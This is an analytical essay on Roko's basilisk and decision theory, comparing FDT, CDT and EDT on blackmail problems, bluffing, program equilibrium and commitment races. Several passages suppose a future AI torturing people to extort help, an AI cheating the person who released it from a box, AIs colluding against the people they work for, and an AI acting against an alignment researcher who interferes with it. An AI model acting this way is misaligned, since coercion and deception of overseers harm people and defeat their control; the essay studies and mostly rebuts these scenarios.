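In LessWrong's example of Alice and Bob, Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows his exact source code and is certain that someone will one day run it. She can see from the code that Bob will do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. His future behaviour therefore gives her a reason to pay now, without any message from him.

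Part of this example needs no unusual decision theory. If Bob is a machine with fixed instructions to punish non-payers, then Alice's payment causes her to escape punishment, so she should pay even under CDT. Someone would have needed a reason to write those instructions, though. The logical theories become relevant when Bob deliberates, because Alice must then consider what he would decide on finding that she had left him nothing.

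A Bob who follows CDT would spare Alice, for the reasons already given, so she would keep her money. A Bob who follows TDT or UDT can take into account that Alice ran his decision procedure in her head to work out what he would do. Her forecast and his decision are like the answers of the two calculators. She foresaw whichever answer the procedure gives, so she had reason to pay only if that answer is "punish". He may therefore conclude that punishing non-payers is the better policy, and carry it out even if she did not pay. LessWrong says only that such a Bob can "seemingly" blackmail her, and the qualification is justified because the result depends on several assumptions.

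The classification in MacDermott and colleagues helps isolate those that concern Bob's reasoning. They sort decision theories by whether the agent updates on what it has observed, and by whether it considers evidence, physical causes alone, or both physical causes and logical dependence. The six resulting theories include FDT and a variant of it that updates. The first three columns below give their results. The last column, which is not in their paper, applies the same definitions to a Bob who has found that Alice left him nothing.

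| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes, B full | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy | Bob, when Alice has not paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Spares her |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Spares her |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Spares her |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | May punish her |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect | Spares her |
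| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | May punish her |

Bob can see that he has no money, just as the agent with transparent boxes can see the million. If he takes that as given, punishing Alice only leaves him worse off, whichever kind of dependence he recognizes. He has a motive to punish her only if he assesses the policy as if her decision were still open.

Refusing to update is not enough by itself, as the row for updateless CDT shows. In the transparent-boxes case, the agent's disposition existed before the predictor studied it, and it physically caused his prediction. Alice made her forecast before anyone had built Bob, so nothing about him caused it. At most, her forecast and Bob both derive from the same design. So Bob must also regard her forecast as logically dependent on his decision, or at least as evidence about it.

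The argument also assumes that Alice knows Bob's code exactly, that she has no doubt he will exist, and that each knows the other is reasoning this way. People who worry about a future AI have nothing like its source code. Alice must also be someone who does what Bob wants when she foresees punishment. If she would refuse in any case, Bob gains nothing from his policy and is worse off for carrying it out.

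### Objections to FDT and the replies

Most academic decision theorists reject FDT. One of them, Wolfgang Schwarz, explains in *On Functional Decision Theory* why he found serious faults in the FDT paper when he refereed it for a philosophy journal. In one of his examples, a man can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that the man is already being blackmailed, so avoiding blackmail is not an option. He calls the advice insane, though he concedes that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises. The same objection applies to an AI that punishes people who have already kept their money instead of donating it.

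Another of his cases comes even closer to Roko's. A man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having them. Roko's AI is in a similar position. It exists whatever it does next, yet it is supposed to accept a loss because agents that accept such losses are more likely to have come into existence. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* accepts this result and says that agents who do well will have the children.

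Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a case in which the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but she can see that it contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he predicted that she would take the right box. He makes only one error in a trillion trillion cases. Under FDT, she should take the left box. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

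Abram Demski, who works on these theories, replied under MacAskill's essay that a decision problem should specify how agents end up in it, and that one should judge a policy by its results across all the cases this produces. People with a policy of going left save $100 almost every time and burn to death once in 10²⁴ cases. By that standard, going left is the better policy unless they would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid such a death. The critics don't dispute the arithmetic, but they deny that it matters to someone who can see the bomb.

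FDT's other main difficulty is technical. A function that gives one output for a certain input can't give a different one, any more than 6288 + 1048 can equal something other than 7336. An agent using FDT therefore has to work out what would be true if a mathematical falsehood were true. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, including that box B is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but say people manage it well enough in practice. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover what depends logically on its decisions.

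MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same computation. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same thing if the sign means "positive" in that country, and different things if it means "negative", but their physical properties don't determine which reading is correct. This matters a good deal for the basilisk, because a donor's thoughts resemble the AI's decision procedure far less than one calculator resembles the other. If it is unclear whether her vague thoughts about a future AI count as running that procedure, it is equally unclear whether the AI has any motive to punish her.

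Both critics think CDT can keep what is attractive about FDT. MacAskill suggests using CDT to assess dispositions as well as acts, so keeping a promise might be the wrong act but come from the right disposition. Schwarz would instead change what the agent cares about. Someone too proud to submit to blackmail will refuse without needing a new decision theory, and blackmailers who know this will leave him alone. On either proposal, an AI that punishes people would have to get its vengeful disposition from its makers or its training, not from reasoning about donors who lived before it.

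### The dispute in 2026

The argument revived in the summer of 2026. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, posted in June, disputes the claim that FDT gets its followers the most utility. Its objections are that adopting FDT will make you sad because academic philosophers will think you silly, and that a government could torture everyone who believes in it. Yudkowsky and Soares had already excluded cases like the second as unfair, because such cases penalize agents for their theory rather than their choices. But they had also admitted that they could not define fairness precisely.

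*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, from July, answers MacAskill and Schwarz with a modified theory. The agent starts with whatever CDT recommends. It then looks elsewhere for processes that match its own decision process, by ordinary means such as comparing code or testing whether the two ever diverge. If it finds a likely match that it can exploit, it weights the benefit by the probability that the match is real. If it finds none, it follows CDT. MacAskill's calculators present no problem because the agent only needs to be able to translate between the two machines' answers, which it can do.

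An AI built on this plan would punish past donors only if it could show that their thoughts had matched its own decision process closely enough to be worth exploiting. If the donors had died, it could not compare code with them or run tests on them. It might have their writings or reconstructions of their minds, but without such evidence it would fall back on causal decision theory (CDT) and spare them.

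The same essay argues that problems in which a predictor responds to what an agent would do in some other situation are games between two players, and that players often accept a loss in one branch of a game to gain in the others. The idea has a precedent in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), where a correspondent suggests that people go wrong by failing to formalize problems that contain good predictors, not by having the wrong decision theories. The July essay also criticizes CDT, citing a 2021 article by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer in which a follower of CDT faces a reliable predictor and accepts a bet that loses money on average.

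*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, also from July, drops the claim that FDT's odd choices are rational. It proposes that people commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. They would then behave as FDT recommends without having to believe anything strange about changing the past. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this gives up on the question of what "rational" means, which the commenter thought was more important than making the advice easier to accept.

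The proposal weakens Roko's argument. The uncontroversial reason to make such a commitment is that other people will treat you better from then on. An AI has that reason on its first day, but the reason doesn't apply to people who had already decided how much to give. To extend the commitment to them, the AI would need the stronger claim that its decision helps determine what they expected. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which introduces the series that includes the commitment essay, argues that the full theory does need metaphysical assumptions of this sort, and that they are true.

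### What each theory implies for Roko's argument

An AI's motive to punish depends on the decision theory it follows, which need not be the correct one. Its makers might build a particular theory into it, or its training might produce one that nobody chose. The correct theory matters mainly because a superintelligence might find and adopt it.

If causal decision theory (CDT) is correct, the AI has no motive to punish people for what they did before it existed, and rewriting itself would not give it one. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* considers a CDT agent that will soon play the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, where each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copy exists, under CDT, the agent should change its own code so that it will cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change. Once the copy exists, it has no reason to do so, since changing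 its own code no longer affects the copy's. Such an agent will rewrite itself to respect predictions based on its later self, but it will still ignore any that people made from earlier information, including every forecast that Roko's readers made in 2010.

If EDT is correct, the AI still has no motive to punish once it knows what people did. It would learn nothing new about a gift already in the records from finding itself inclined to punish the donor. An AI that has not yet looked at the records is a possible exception. It might treat its own resolve to punish as evidence that people gave more, and commit to punishing before it looks. But it would know from the start that it existed and roughly when it was created, so it would already have most of the evidence that the resolve could provide. Updateless EDT sets even this knowledge aside, and can recommend punishment without any theory of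 what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true. The technical objections to FDT therefore don't rule out every theory on which Roko's AI might punish people.

If a logical decision theory is correct, the argument that punishment comes too late does not hold in general. An AI that followed FDT would not spare people just because they had already made their decisions. It would compare policies, and in the game used here it would punish non-helpers only if more than one person in six helped because of that policy. That count excludes people who give out of a general dread of AI, and people who have read about the basilisk but would have given just as much to an AI that was bluffing.

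## How much each side must know about the other

An AI that wants people to fear it can let them believe it will punish them and then not do so. Yudkowsky raised this in his 2014 comment as a further obstacle to Roko's argument. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* quotes him as writing that a blackmailing AI would much prefer people to believe in the blackmail "without actually expending resources on following through". Unlike the objection that punishment comes too late, this one doesn't depend on causal decision theory.

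Yudkowsky compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Each player does best by betraying another who cooperates in the expectation of cooperation. For Roko's AI, betrayal would mean not torturing anyone. A person could rule this out only with very strong knowledge of the AI. Yudkowsky thought two AIs might have such knowledge of each other, but that nobody, including himself, could get it about a future AI even by trying. Nor would anyone have a reason to try. Two players who want to cooperate both gain from understanding each other, but a blackmail victim who worked hard to understand her blackmailer would only give it a reason to carry out the threat.

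He added that he knew of other obstacles but was withholding them in case this one had a flaw. Readers can therefore judge only the published argument.

### Punishing or bluffing

The previous section compared punishing people who don't help with sparing everyone. A third policy is bluffing, which takes the AI no effort. Roko's post and its retellings make people fear punishment, so the AI doesn't have to send a message and only has to leave people alone afterwards.

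Let *B* be what the AI gains if a person complies, and *c* what it costs to punish her if she doesn't. Let *p* be the probability that she complies if the AI would really punish her, and *q* the probability that she complies if it would only bluff. The average value of each policy to the AI is:

- Punishing: *pB* − (1 − *p*)*c*
- Bluffing: *qB*

Punishing is therefore better only if

(*p* − *q*)*B* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

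The left side is what the AI gains from the extra compliance it gets by really punishing, and the right side is what it loses by punishing those who hold out. With *B* at 5 and *c* at 1, as in the earlier game, punishing is worthwhile when more than one person in six complies, as before, if nobody would comply with a bluffer. If four people in ten would comply with a bluffer, punishing is worthwhile only when more than half would comply with a punisher.

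If people can't tell the two kinds of AI apart, then *p* = *q* and the left side is zero. Bluffing is then better however frightened people are, unless everyone complies, in which case there is nobody to punish and the two policies have the same result. Suppose a reader of Roko's post is so terrified that she would comply with probability 0.9 in either case. On average, the AI gets 0.9*B* from her by bluffing and 0.9*B* − 0.1*c* by punishing. Her neighbour finds the idea ridiculous and would never comply, so the AI gets nothing from him by bluffing and loses *c* by punishing.

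Roko thought that people who had considered his argument were in the most danger, because the incentive would work better on them. That follows only if considering the argument makes them better at telling an AI that would punish them from one that is bluffing. If it just makes them more afraid, it raises *p* and *q* together and gives the AI no reason to carry out the punishment.

### When punishment is cheap

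The objection looks weaker if punishing someone costs the AI very little. The condition can also take the form

*p* − *q* > (1 − *q*) × *c*/(*B* + *c*).

Suppose *c* is one thousandth of *B*. If few people would comply with a bluffer, a difference in compliance of about a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make punishing worthwhile. For example, if 10 per cent would comply with a bluffer and 10.1 per cent with a punisher, the AI does better by punishing the remaining 89.9 per cent than by bluffing.

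A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* made a version of this point in reply to Yudkowsky's argument. If torture slightly raises the probability that people cooperate, and their cooperation makes the AI more likely to exist, the AI might think the torture worth the resources. This is the best reply to the bluffing argument, and Newcomb's problem offers some support for it. There, too, the possible gain is a thousand times what the agent gives up, so even a predictor barely better than a coin toss gives the agent reason to take one box. The opaque box only has to be full a tenth of a percentage point more often for people who take one box than for people who take both. Nate Soares, who doubts that people can strike bargains of this kind with an AI, accepts the point about weak predictors in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He requires that the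 predictor's action be "at least minimally sensitive" to what the agent will do.

One thousandth may even be too high. Soares puts a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources in the reachable universe. Suppose one person's help raises the AI's chance of getting all those resources by one in a trillion. Then *B* is worth a trillion star systems, while punishing one person would presumably take far less than one star system. That makes *c*/*B* smaller than 10⁻¹², so a correlation much too faint for any experiment to detect would be enough.

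Someone defending Roko could add that a faint correlation doesn't require a person to understand an entire superintelligence. A weak chess player can't foresee a strong program's moves, but she can be fairly sure it won't give away its queen for nothing. Similarly, a person might foresee the one decision that concerns her without knowing much else about the AI.

### What a person can tell

She can make the chess prediction because it follows from what the program is trying to achieve. The AI's goal implies that it would like her help and would rather not give anything up for it. That is true both of an AI that would punish her and of one that is bluffing, so it doesn't help her tell them apart.

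She might instead try to reason out what the AI will do. If punishing is the rational policy, a superintelligence will presumably realize this, and if she realizes it too, her fear will match what the AI does. But the policy is rational only if *p* is sufficiently greater than *q*, which depends on how well people like her can tell what the AI will do. If she assumes they can't tell, she should conclude that the AI will bluff. To conclude that it will punish, she has to assume the ability she is trying to establish.

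Soares describes a case in which someone has much better information and still fails. A woman has a paperclip-making AI locked in a box and offers to release it in return for half the universe. She studies its code, doesn't fully understand it, and guesses that there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep the bargain. That gives her a quarter of the universe in expectation, so she opens the box. Much later, the AI considers whether she would have kept the box shut if it had been going to cheat her. It keeps everything, because she was guessing and would have opened the box anyway. Soares writes that plenty of treacherous AIs "all look the same to you".

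The AI in this story breaks a promise, whereas Roko's AI would be failing to carry out a threat. In both cases, the AI has reason to follow through at a loss to itself only if the person's choice depended on whether it would. The donors of 2010 didn't even have code they could study to predict what the AI would do.

An AI that could shape its own mind might make the problem worse. Soares imagines one that hides a password in a part of its code too obscure for a human to follow. The AI deals honestly with anyone who finds the password, such as another superintelligence, because finding it shows that they understand the code well enough to detect cheating. The human doesn't find it, so the AI cheats her. In the same way, an AI could carry out its threats against minds that can check whether it will, and bluff everyone else.

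Soares argues that the AI could be almost certain that a particular person couldn't tell whether it would keep the bargain. He has an imaginary questioner ask whether the AI could put the probability that the person's decision depended on its own below 1 in 10²⁴, low enough that keeping the bargain wouldn't be worth even a star system. He answers, "Frankly: yes," and compares this to the evidence from 75 or so coin tosses, though 80 would be closer. He reasons that anyone who succeeded in reading the AI would leave traces, while someone who failed would often have been looking at entirely the wrong thing, and the AI could see that too.

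People on LessWrong have since used this answer against Roko's argument. If the probability that a person's choice tracked the AI's real policy is 10⁻²⁴, then *p* − *q* is at most 10⁻²⁴. With *c* at one thousandth of *B*, the extra compliance is too small by a factor of roughly 10²¹. But Soares offers the figure as a guess, and showing that *p* − *q* is extremely small isn't enough, because punishment might use far less than a thousandth of *B*. If *B* is worth a trillion star systems and punishing someone uses a trillionth of one, *c*/*B* is also 10⁻²⁴, and the two sides of the condition are about equal.

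A better argument is that nobody has given a reason to expect the difference to be positive. Someone who thinks harder about a future AI might detect a real punisher's threat, which could make her slightly more likely to comply or, if she decides to resist, slightly less likely. If the AI examines her life and finds no connection between her choice and its own policy, it has no basis for assuming a tiny effect in its favour rather than against it. Its best estimate of *p* − *q* is then zero, so torture isn't worthwhile if it uses any resources at all.

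Some correlations between compliance and punishment would also come only from a common cause. Suppose a vengeful culture tends to produce both people who give in to threats and engineers who build AIs that carry out threats. Compliance would then be more common in worlds where the AI punishes, but the AI's decision would not affect compliance, just as smoking does not affect cancer in the lesion example. An AI following functional decision theory (FDT) would ignore the correlation. An AI following updateless evidential decision theory might not, so the objection is somewhat weaker if the AI follows that theory.

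### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied cases in which the players do know enough about each other. In the simplest case, two programs play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's source code before it moves. In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call this program CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate with each other, and no program can defect against CliqueBot while CliqueBot cooperates.

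In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a "program equilibrium" as a pair of programs where neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are an example, but a fragile one. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one copy's code would make them defect against each other.

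Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would respond to what its opponent does rather than to how the opponent's code is written. Their program, FairBot, starts from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

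The outcome is much less obvious when two FairBots meet, because what each one does depends on what it can prove about the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent, just as both answers did for the person trying to work out whether the AI would punish her. For the programs, a theorem by the logician Martin Löb determines which outcome occurs.

Write □*F* for the statement that *F* has a proof from the axioms. Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove "□*F* implies *F*", then they also prove *F*. Let *F* be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and *G* the statement that the second cooperates with the first. The argument has four steps:

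1. If *G* has a proof, the first program will find it and cooperate, so □*G* implies *F*. In the same way, □*F* implies *G*.
2. A proof of "*F* and *G*" provides a proof of each, so □(*F* and *G*) implies (*F* and *G*). The axioms are strong enough to prove this implication.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove "*F* and *G*".
4. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate.

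*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains intuitively why a FairBot cooperates with its own copy. If one assumes inside the formal system that a proof of cooperation exists, the program's condition for cooperating is met, so it cooperates. Löb's theorem then gives the same conclusion without the assumption. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev and show that it holds even for FairBots written in different programming languages.

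These results are now well established. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of cooperation in the proof checker Lean, with software that writes the proofs for pairs of programs. A real program can't search through proofs of unlimited length, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, under which two copies cooperate once the limit is high enough. Levine lists how high the limit must be as an open problem.

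FairBot cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it would gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore devised PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate. Soares makes the same point about an agent using a logical decision theory, which would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" on it if it had only the rock to deal with. Someone who would obey the basilisk whether or not it was bluffing is like the rock, because the AI can accept her help without ever having been willing to punish her.

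A threat could work in this setting if the victim's program paid only when it could prove that the other program would punish non-payment. It would then always pay a punisher and never a bluffer, so *p* would be 1, *q* would be 0, and the condition would reduce to *B* > 0. Alice could also tell a punisher from a bluffer, since she knew Bob's exact code, but that doesn't settle whether she should pay.

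### Why imagining an AI is not enough

FairBot has its opponent's entire code and can reason about what the opponent will do. A person worrying about a future AI doesn't have the AI's code, because nobody has written it, and she probably wouldn't understand it if she had it. Levine notes that even the engineers who design current systems often can't follow a system's thinking except by reading the text it produces as it reasons, and that newer models can increasingly reason without producing any text.

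*Worrying less about acausal extortion* says that vaguely imagining a hypothetical AI "does not count", and that its author would want at least a planet-sized brain before attempting a deal with one. Brain size may not be the main obstacle, however. The same FAQ quotes Critch's view that agents in such dealings would seldom simulate each other, because short proofs about each other would take much less computation. One anxious commenter found this more frightening than the idea of simulations, presumably because a short proof sounds like something a person could do.

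However, the proof about FairBot is short because it starts from FairBot's code, which is only a few lines long. A proof about a future AI would have to start from true premises about how that AI makes decisions, and nobody has them. A larger brain would help someone reason from such premises but wouldn't supply them, and neither does studying decision theory. Another commenter on the FAQ observes that understanding a decision theory in detail is different from implementing it.

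Certainty isn't strictly necessary. Levine describes logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. An agent could use it to estimate whether an opponent will cooperate while still searching for a proof. This might provide the partial knowledge needed for the reply that punishment would take few resources, but the estimate would still be about a specific program whose code the agent has.

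Newcomb's predictor has at least studied the agent, whereas Roko's argument requires a person in 2010 to predict a superintelligence. The AI may eventually learn a great deal about her from her writings or a reconstruction of her mind, and this would help it work out whether her fear was based on anything real. But that knowledge would not have helped her foresee what the AI would do.

Some alignment researchers spend their careers trying to understand what happens inside AI systems, so they might seem more exposed than Roko's donors. The bluffing argument would not protect a researcher who could read an AI well enough to tell a real threat from a bluff. But Soares suspects that anyone who understood an AI's mind that well could solve most of the alignment problem. The researcher would then do better to use that knowledge to build an aligned AI than to obey the misaligned one.

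### Dealings between AIs

One commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that this kind of extortion probably doesn't work between humans and AIs, but worries about what happens once advanced AI exists, whether or not it is aligned. The argument from ignorance may no longer apply then, because two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code or prove things about each other's behaviour, as FairBot does. Levine warns that this transparency could let AIs collude against the people they work for in ways humans could neither match nor detect. It could also let one AI verify another's threat, which would make *p* − *q* large and give the threatener a reason to follow through.

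Very intelligent agents could still end up carrying out threats, even though both sides would be better off with a settlement that avoided the damage. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that this can happen because agents choose their strategies beforehand, when they are still uncertain about each other. An AI might reasonably commit itself to a threat because most opponents would give in, and then meet one that doesn't. Better knowledge of each other would reduce this risk, but the same knowledge is what makes threats credible.

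People could suffer in such a conflict even if nobody was trying to influence them. If one AI cares about human beings, another might threaten to hurt them to get something from the first. The victims would be hostages, whether or not they had worked on alignment or heard of Roko.

The caveat doesn't revive the threat against people for what they have already done, because they chose without being able to tell a punisher from a bluffer. Nothing AIs later learn about each other can change that. The caveat might matter to someone who still has to choose once such systems exist. If an AI she trusted gave her a machine-checked proof that another AI would punish her, her decision could depend on what that AI would do, and the bluffing argument would no longer apply to her.

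## Whether refusing to give in removes the reason to threaten

Even if someone could verify that an AI would punish her, she would still have to decide whether to give in. If the AI threatens people only because it expects them to give in, she may be safest when it knows she never does, because making a threat that is sure to fail would only leave the AI worse off.

Yudkowsky compares an agent facing threats with a rock, in a passage that *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes. Behaving like a rock is simple and takes few resources, he argues, so a rational agent that is doing worse than a rock would do should copy the rock. He makes an exception for an opponent that will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions. Otherwise, he thinks an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of trade, but "doesn't benefit from building into itself a capacity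 to respond to threats".

### The blackmail problems

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes three attempts to extort money from an AI that trades on the stock market. In each, the extortionist is an honest researcher who can predict the AI's behaviour perfectly from its source code.

The first, evidential blackmail, involves no threat. The AI thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay if he sent it a message asking for $100 million. He sends the message if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message also explains all this to the AI.

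Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the AI pays because paying would prove that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. An AI that pays loses $100 million in the 99.6 per cent of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, or $100.2 million on average. An AI that refuses loses an average of $600,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT) and the logical theories, the AI refuses. Someone who donates to an AI project because donating would be a reassuring sign about her own fate makes the same mistake as the AI that pays.

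In counterfactual blackmail, the threat is real. The researcher has a virus that would crash the market and cost him and the AI at least $150 million each. Once he releases it, only a payment of $100 million within a day will stop it. He hates risk, so he releases it only if he is quite sure that the AI will pay. After the release, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An AI that would refuse never has to deal with the virus. Even CDT recommends refusing if the AI applies it to policies rather than single acts, because the AI's disposition causes the researcher's prediction.

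Retro blackmail changes the order of events. The researcher works from a copy of the AI's original code, and the AI can rewrite itself after he takes the copy but before he decides whether to use the virus. It would do best to bind itself to refuse, since he could foresee this from the original code. Under CDT, however, nothing the AI does now affects what he reads in the copy. If the copied code would lead the AI to bind itself, the AI is safe anyway. If not, he will use the virus, and the AI had better remain free to pay. An AI certain of the second case would even pay $49 million to avoid the modification, because being unable to pay the researcher would cost it $50 million more than paying him.

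| Case | EDT | CDT | CDT applied to policies | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential blackmail | Pays | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse |
| Counterfactual blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses | Refuse |
| Retro blackmail | Pays, unless it has bound itself | Pays | Pays | Refuse |

Updateless and functional decision theory (UDT and FDT) recommend refusing in the last case because the AI and the researcher's copy of it run the same computation. The paper doesn't work through evidential decision theory (EDT) for that case, but an AI that treated its decision to bind itself as evidence about the researcher's prediction would seem to have a reason to bind itself.

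Critics of the logical theories can accept that a reputation for refusing is useful, but they disagree with those theories about what to do if a threat arrives anyway. Schwarz specifies that the victim in his $1 blackmail case is certain never to face such a choice again, so her refusal can't serve as a signal to anyone.

Derek Parfit had told a similar story in 1984. Two men share an island, and one of them, who always carries out his threats, forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow up the island. The second man makes himself visibly disposed to ignore all threats, and his slavery ends. Then the first man forgets this and threatens him again over a coconut. The second man refuses, and the first man blows up the island, killing them both. Parfit thought it was rational for the second man to acquire this disposition but irrational to act on it. Followers of FDT think both were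 rational.

### How accurate the threatener has to be

Refusing works in these cases because the researcher never makes a mistake. *Functional Decision Theory* considers what happens if he does, using a version called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, and only a payment of $1,000 can stop it. Suppose she runs it on everyone who would pay, and by mistake on 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse. People who pay lose $1,000, and people who refuse lose an average of $900, so under FDT the victim refuses even with the letter in her hand. With an error rate of 0.11 per cent, people who refuse lose an average of $1,100, so FDT recommends paying. (The paper prints the second rate as 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip, since a refuser would then lose only $110.)

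More generally, suppose a threatener predicts correctly with probability *a* whether someone would pay, threatens those it expects to pay, and punishes any of them who refuse. Let *d* be the cost of paying and *h* the harm of the punishment. Someone who pays when threatened has an expected loss of *ad*, and someone who refuses has an expected loss of (1 − *a*)*h*. Refusing is therefore better only if

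*a* > *h*/(*h* + *d*).

With *d* at 10 and *h* at 1,000, the expected losses are:

| Accuracy | Someone who pays | Someone who refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 9.99 | 1 |

The threatener has to be right slightly more than 99 per cent of the time for refusing to be the better policy. If *h* rises to a million, the threatener can make no more than about one mistake in 100,000. So the worse the threatened punishment, the more a refuser depends on the threatener's accuracy. This is a problem for anyone who relies on refusal as an answer to the basilisk, because nothing in the story limits how bad the torture could be.

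However, these figures hold only if the threatener keeps making threats. Suppose it gains 10 from each payment, loses 20 each time it punishes someone, and predicts who will pay with 0.9 accuracy. If a fraction *f* of people would pay, it makes an average of 9*f* − 2(1 − *f*), or 11*f* − 2, per person. Once fewer than two people in eleven would pay, it does better to threaten nobody, which also spares the refusers it would have misjudged. Each person who refuses therefore helps protect everyone else, although she bears the risk herself.

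*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that many people may feel strongly that one shouldn't give in to extortion because doing so encourages others to try it. It also says that carrying out a threat can benefit the threatener, as when mafia members gain respect, but that the effects on the threatener are probably harmful more often than not.

### Threats and offers

An agent that refused every demand would do badly. In Parfit's hitchhiker case, a man stranded in the desert is better off being someone who would pay a driver for rescuing him. If the driver had abandoned him there herself in order to collect the money, she would be extorting him, even though his choice would look exactly the same.

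The difference depends on the baseline, meaning what would have happened to him if she had expected to get nothing from him. Turning down an offer leaves him no worse off than the baseline, while an unsuccessful threat leaves him worse off. If stranded men are willing to pay, honest drivers have a reason to look for them, but if men also pay the people who strand them, dishonest drivers have a reason to strand more.

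A policy of ignoring threats gives no protection against people who would do the harm anyway. A landlord who threatens to evict a tenant for not paying rent wants the flat for somebody who will pay. In Schelling's terms, this is a warning, and a tenant who ignores it on principle will still be evicted. Robbers who could easily kill a farmer and take his whole harvest might demand half of it instead. If they would rather kill him than leave with nothing, his reputation for refusing won't keep them away. Similarly, an AI that wants to stop an alignment researcher from interfering with it has a reason to act against her however firmly she refuses its demands.

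Roko's AI, on the other hand, is making a threat. Donors who give too little end up far worse off than people who never thought about the matter, and the AI wouldn't want to hurt them if it weren't trying to influence them. It could instead have made an offer, by promising donors something better than everyone else would get. Anyone could then ignore it without being worse off than before.

It can be hard to tell a threat from a force of nature. A driver is right to swerve around a boulder that has rolled into the road, because nobody put it there expecting him to swerve. If thieves start rolling boulders into the road because drivers swerve, the boulders are part of a threat. A threatener therefore has a reason to look like a force of nature, or to send an employee who has no authority to negotiate. If it can make itself as unresponsive as a boulder, a victim who follows Yudkowsky's advice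 about rocks will give in.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, each wants to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver can win by visibly throwing out his steering wheel. If both drivers throw out their wheels before seeing the other do it, they crash.

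An agent moves "first" here if the other agent learns of its commitment before committing itself, regardless of which one acts earlier in time. Learning about an opponent can therefore be a disadvantage, so both agents have a reason to commit early, while they still know very little.

In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

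For example, suppose that either AI could gain at most 10, and that the best available agreements lie on straight lines from (0, 10) to (8, 6) and from there to (10, 0), with the first AI's gain written first. The product of the gains is largest at (8, 6), so the first AI demands 8. The gains are equal at (6⅔, 6⅔), so the second AI regards any demand above 6⅔ as bullying. If both have bound themselves, they go to war, even though each thinks its own demand is fair.

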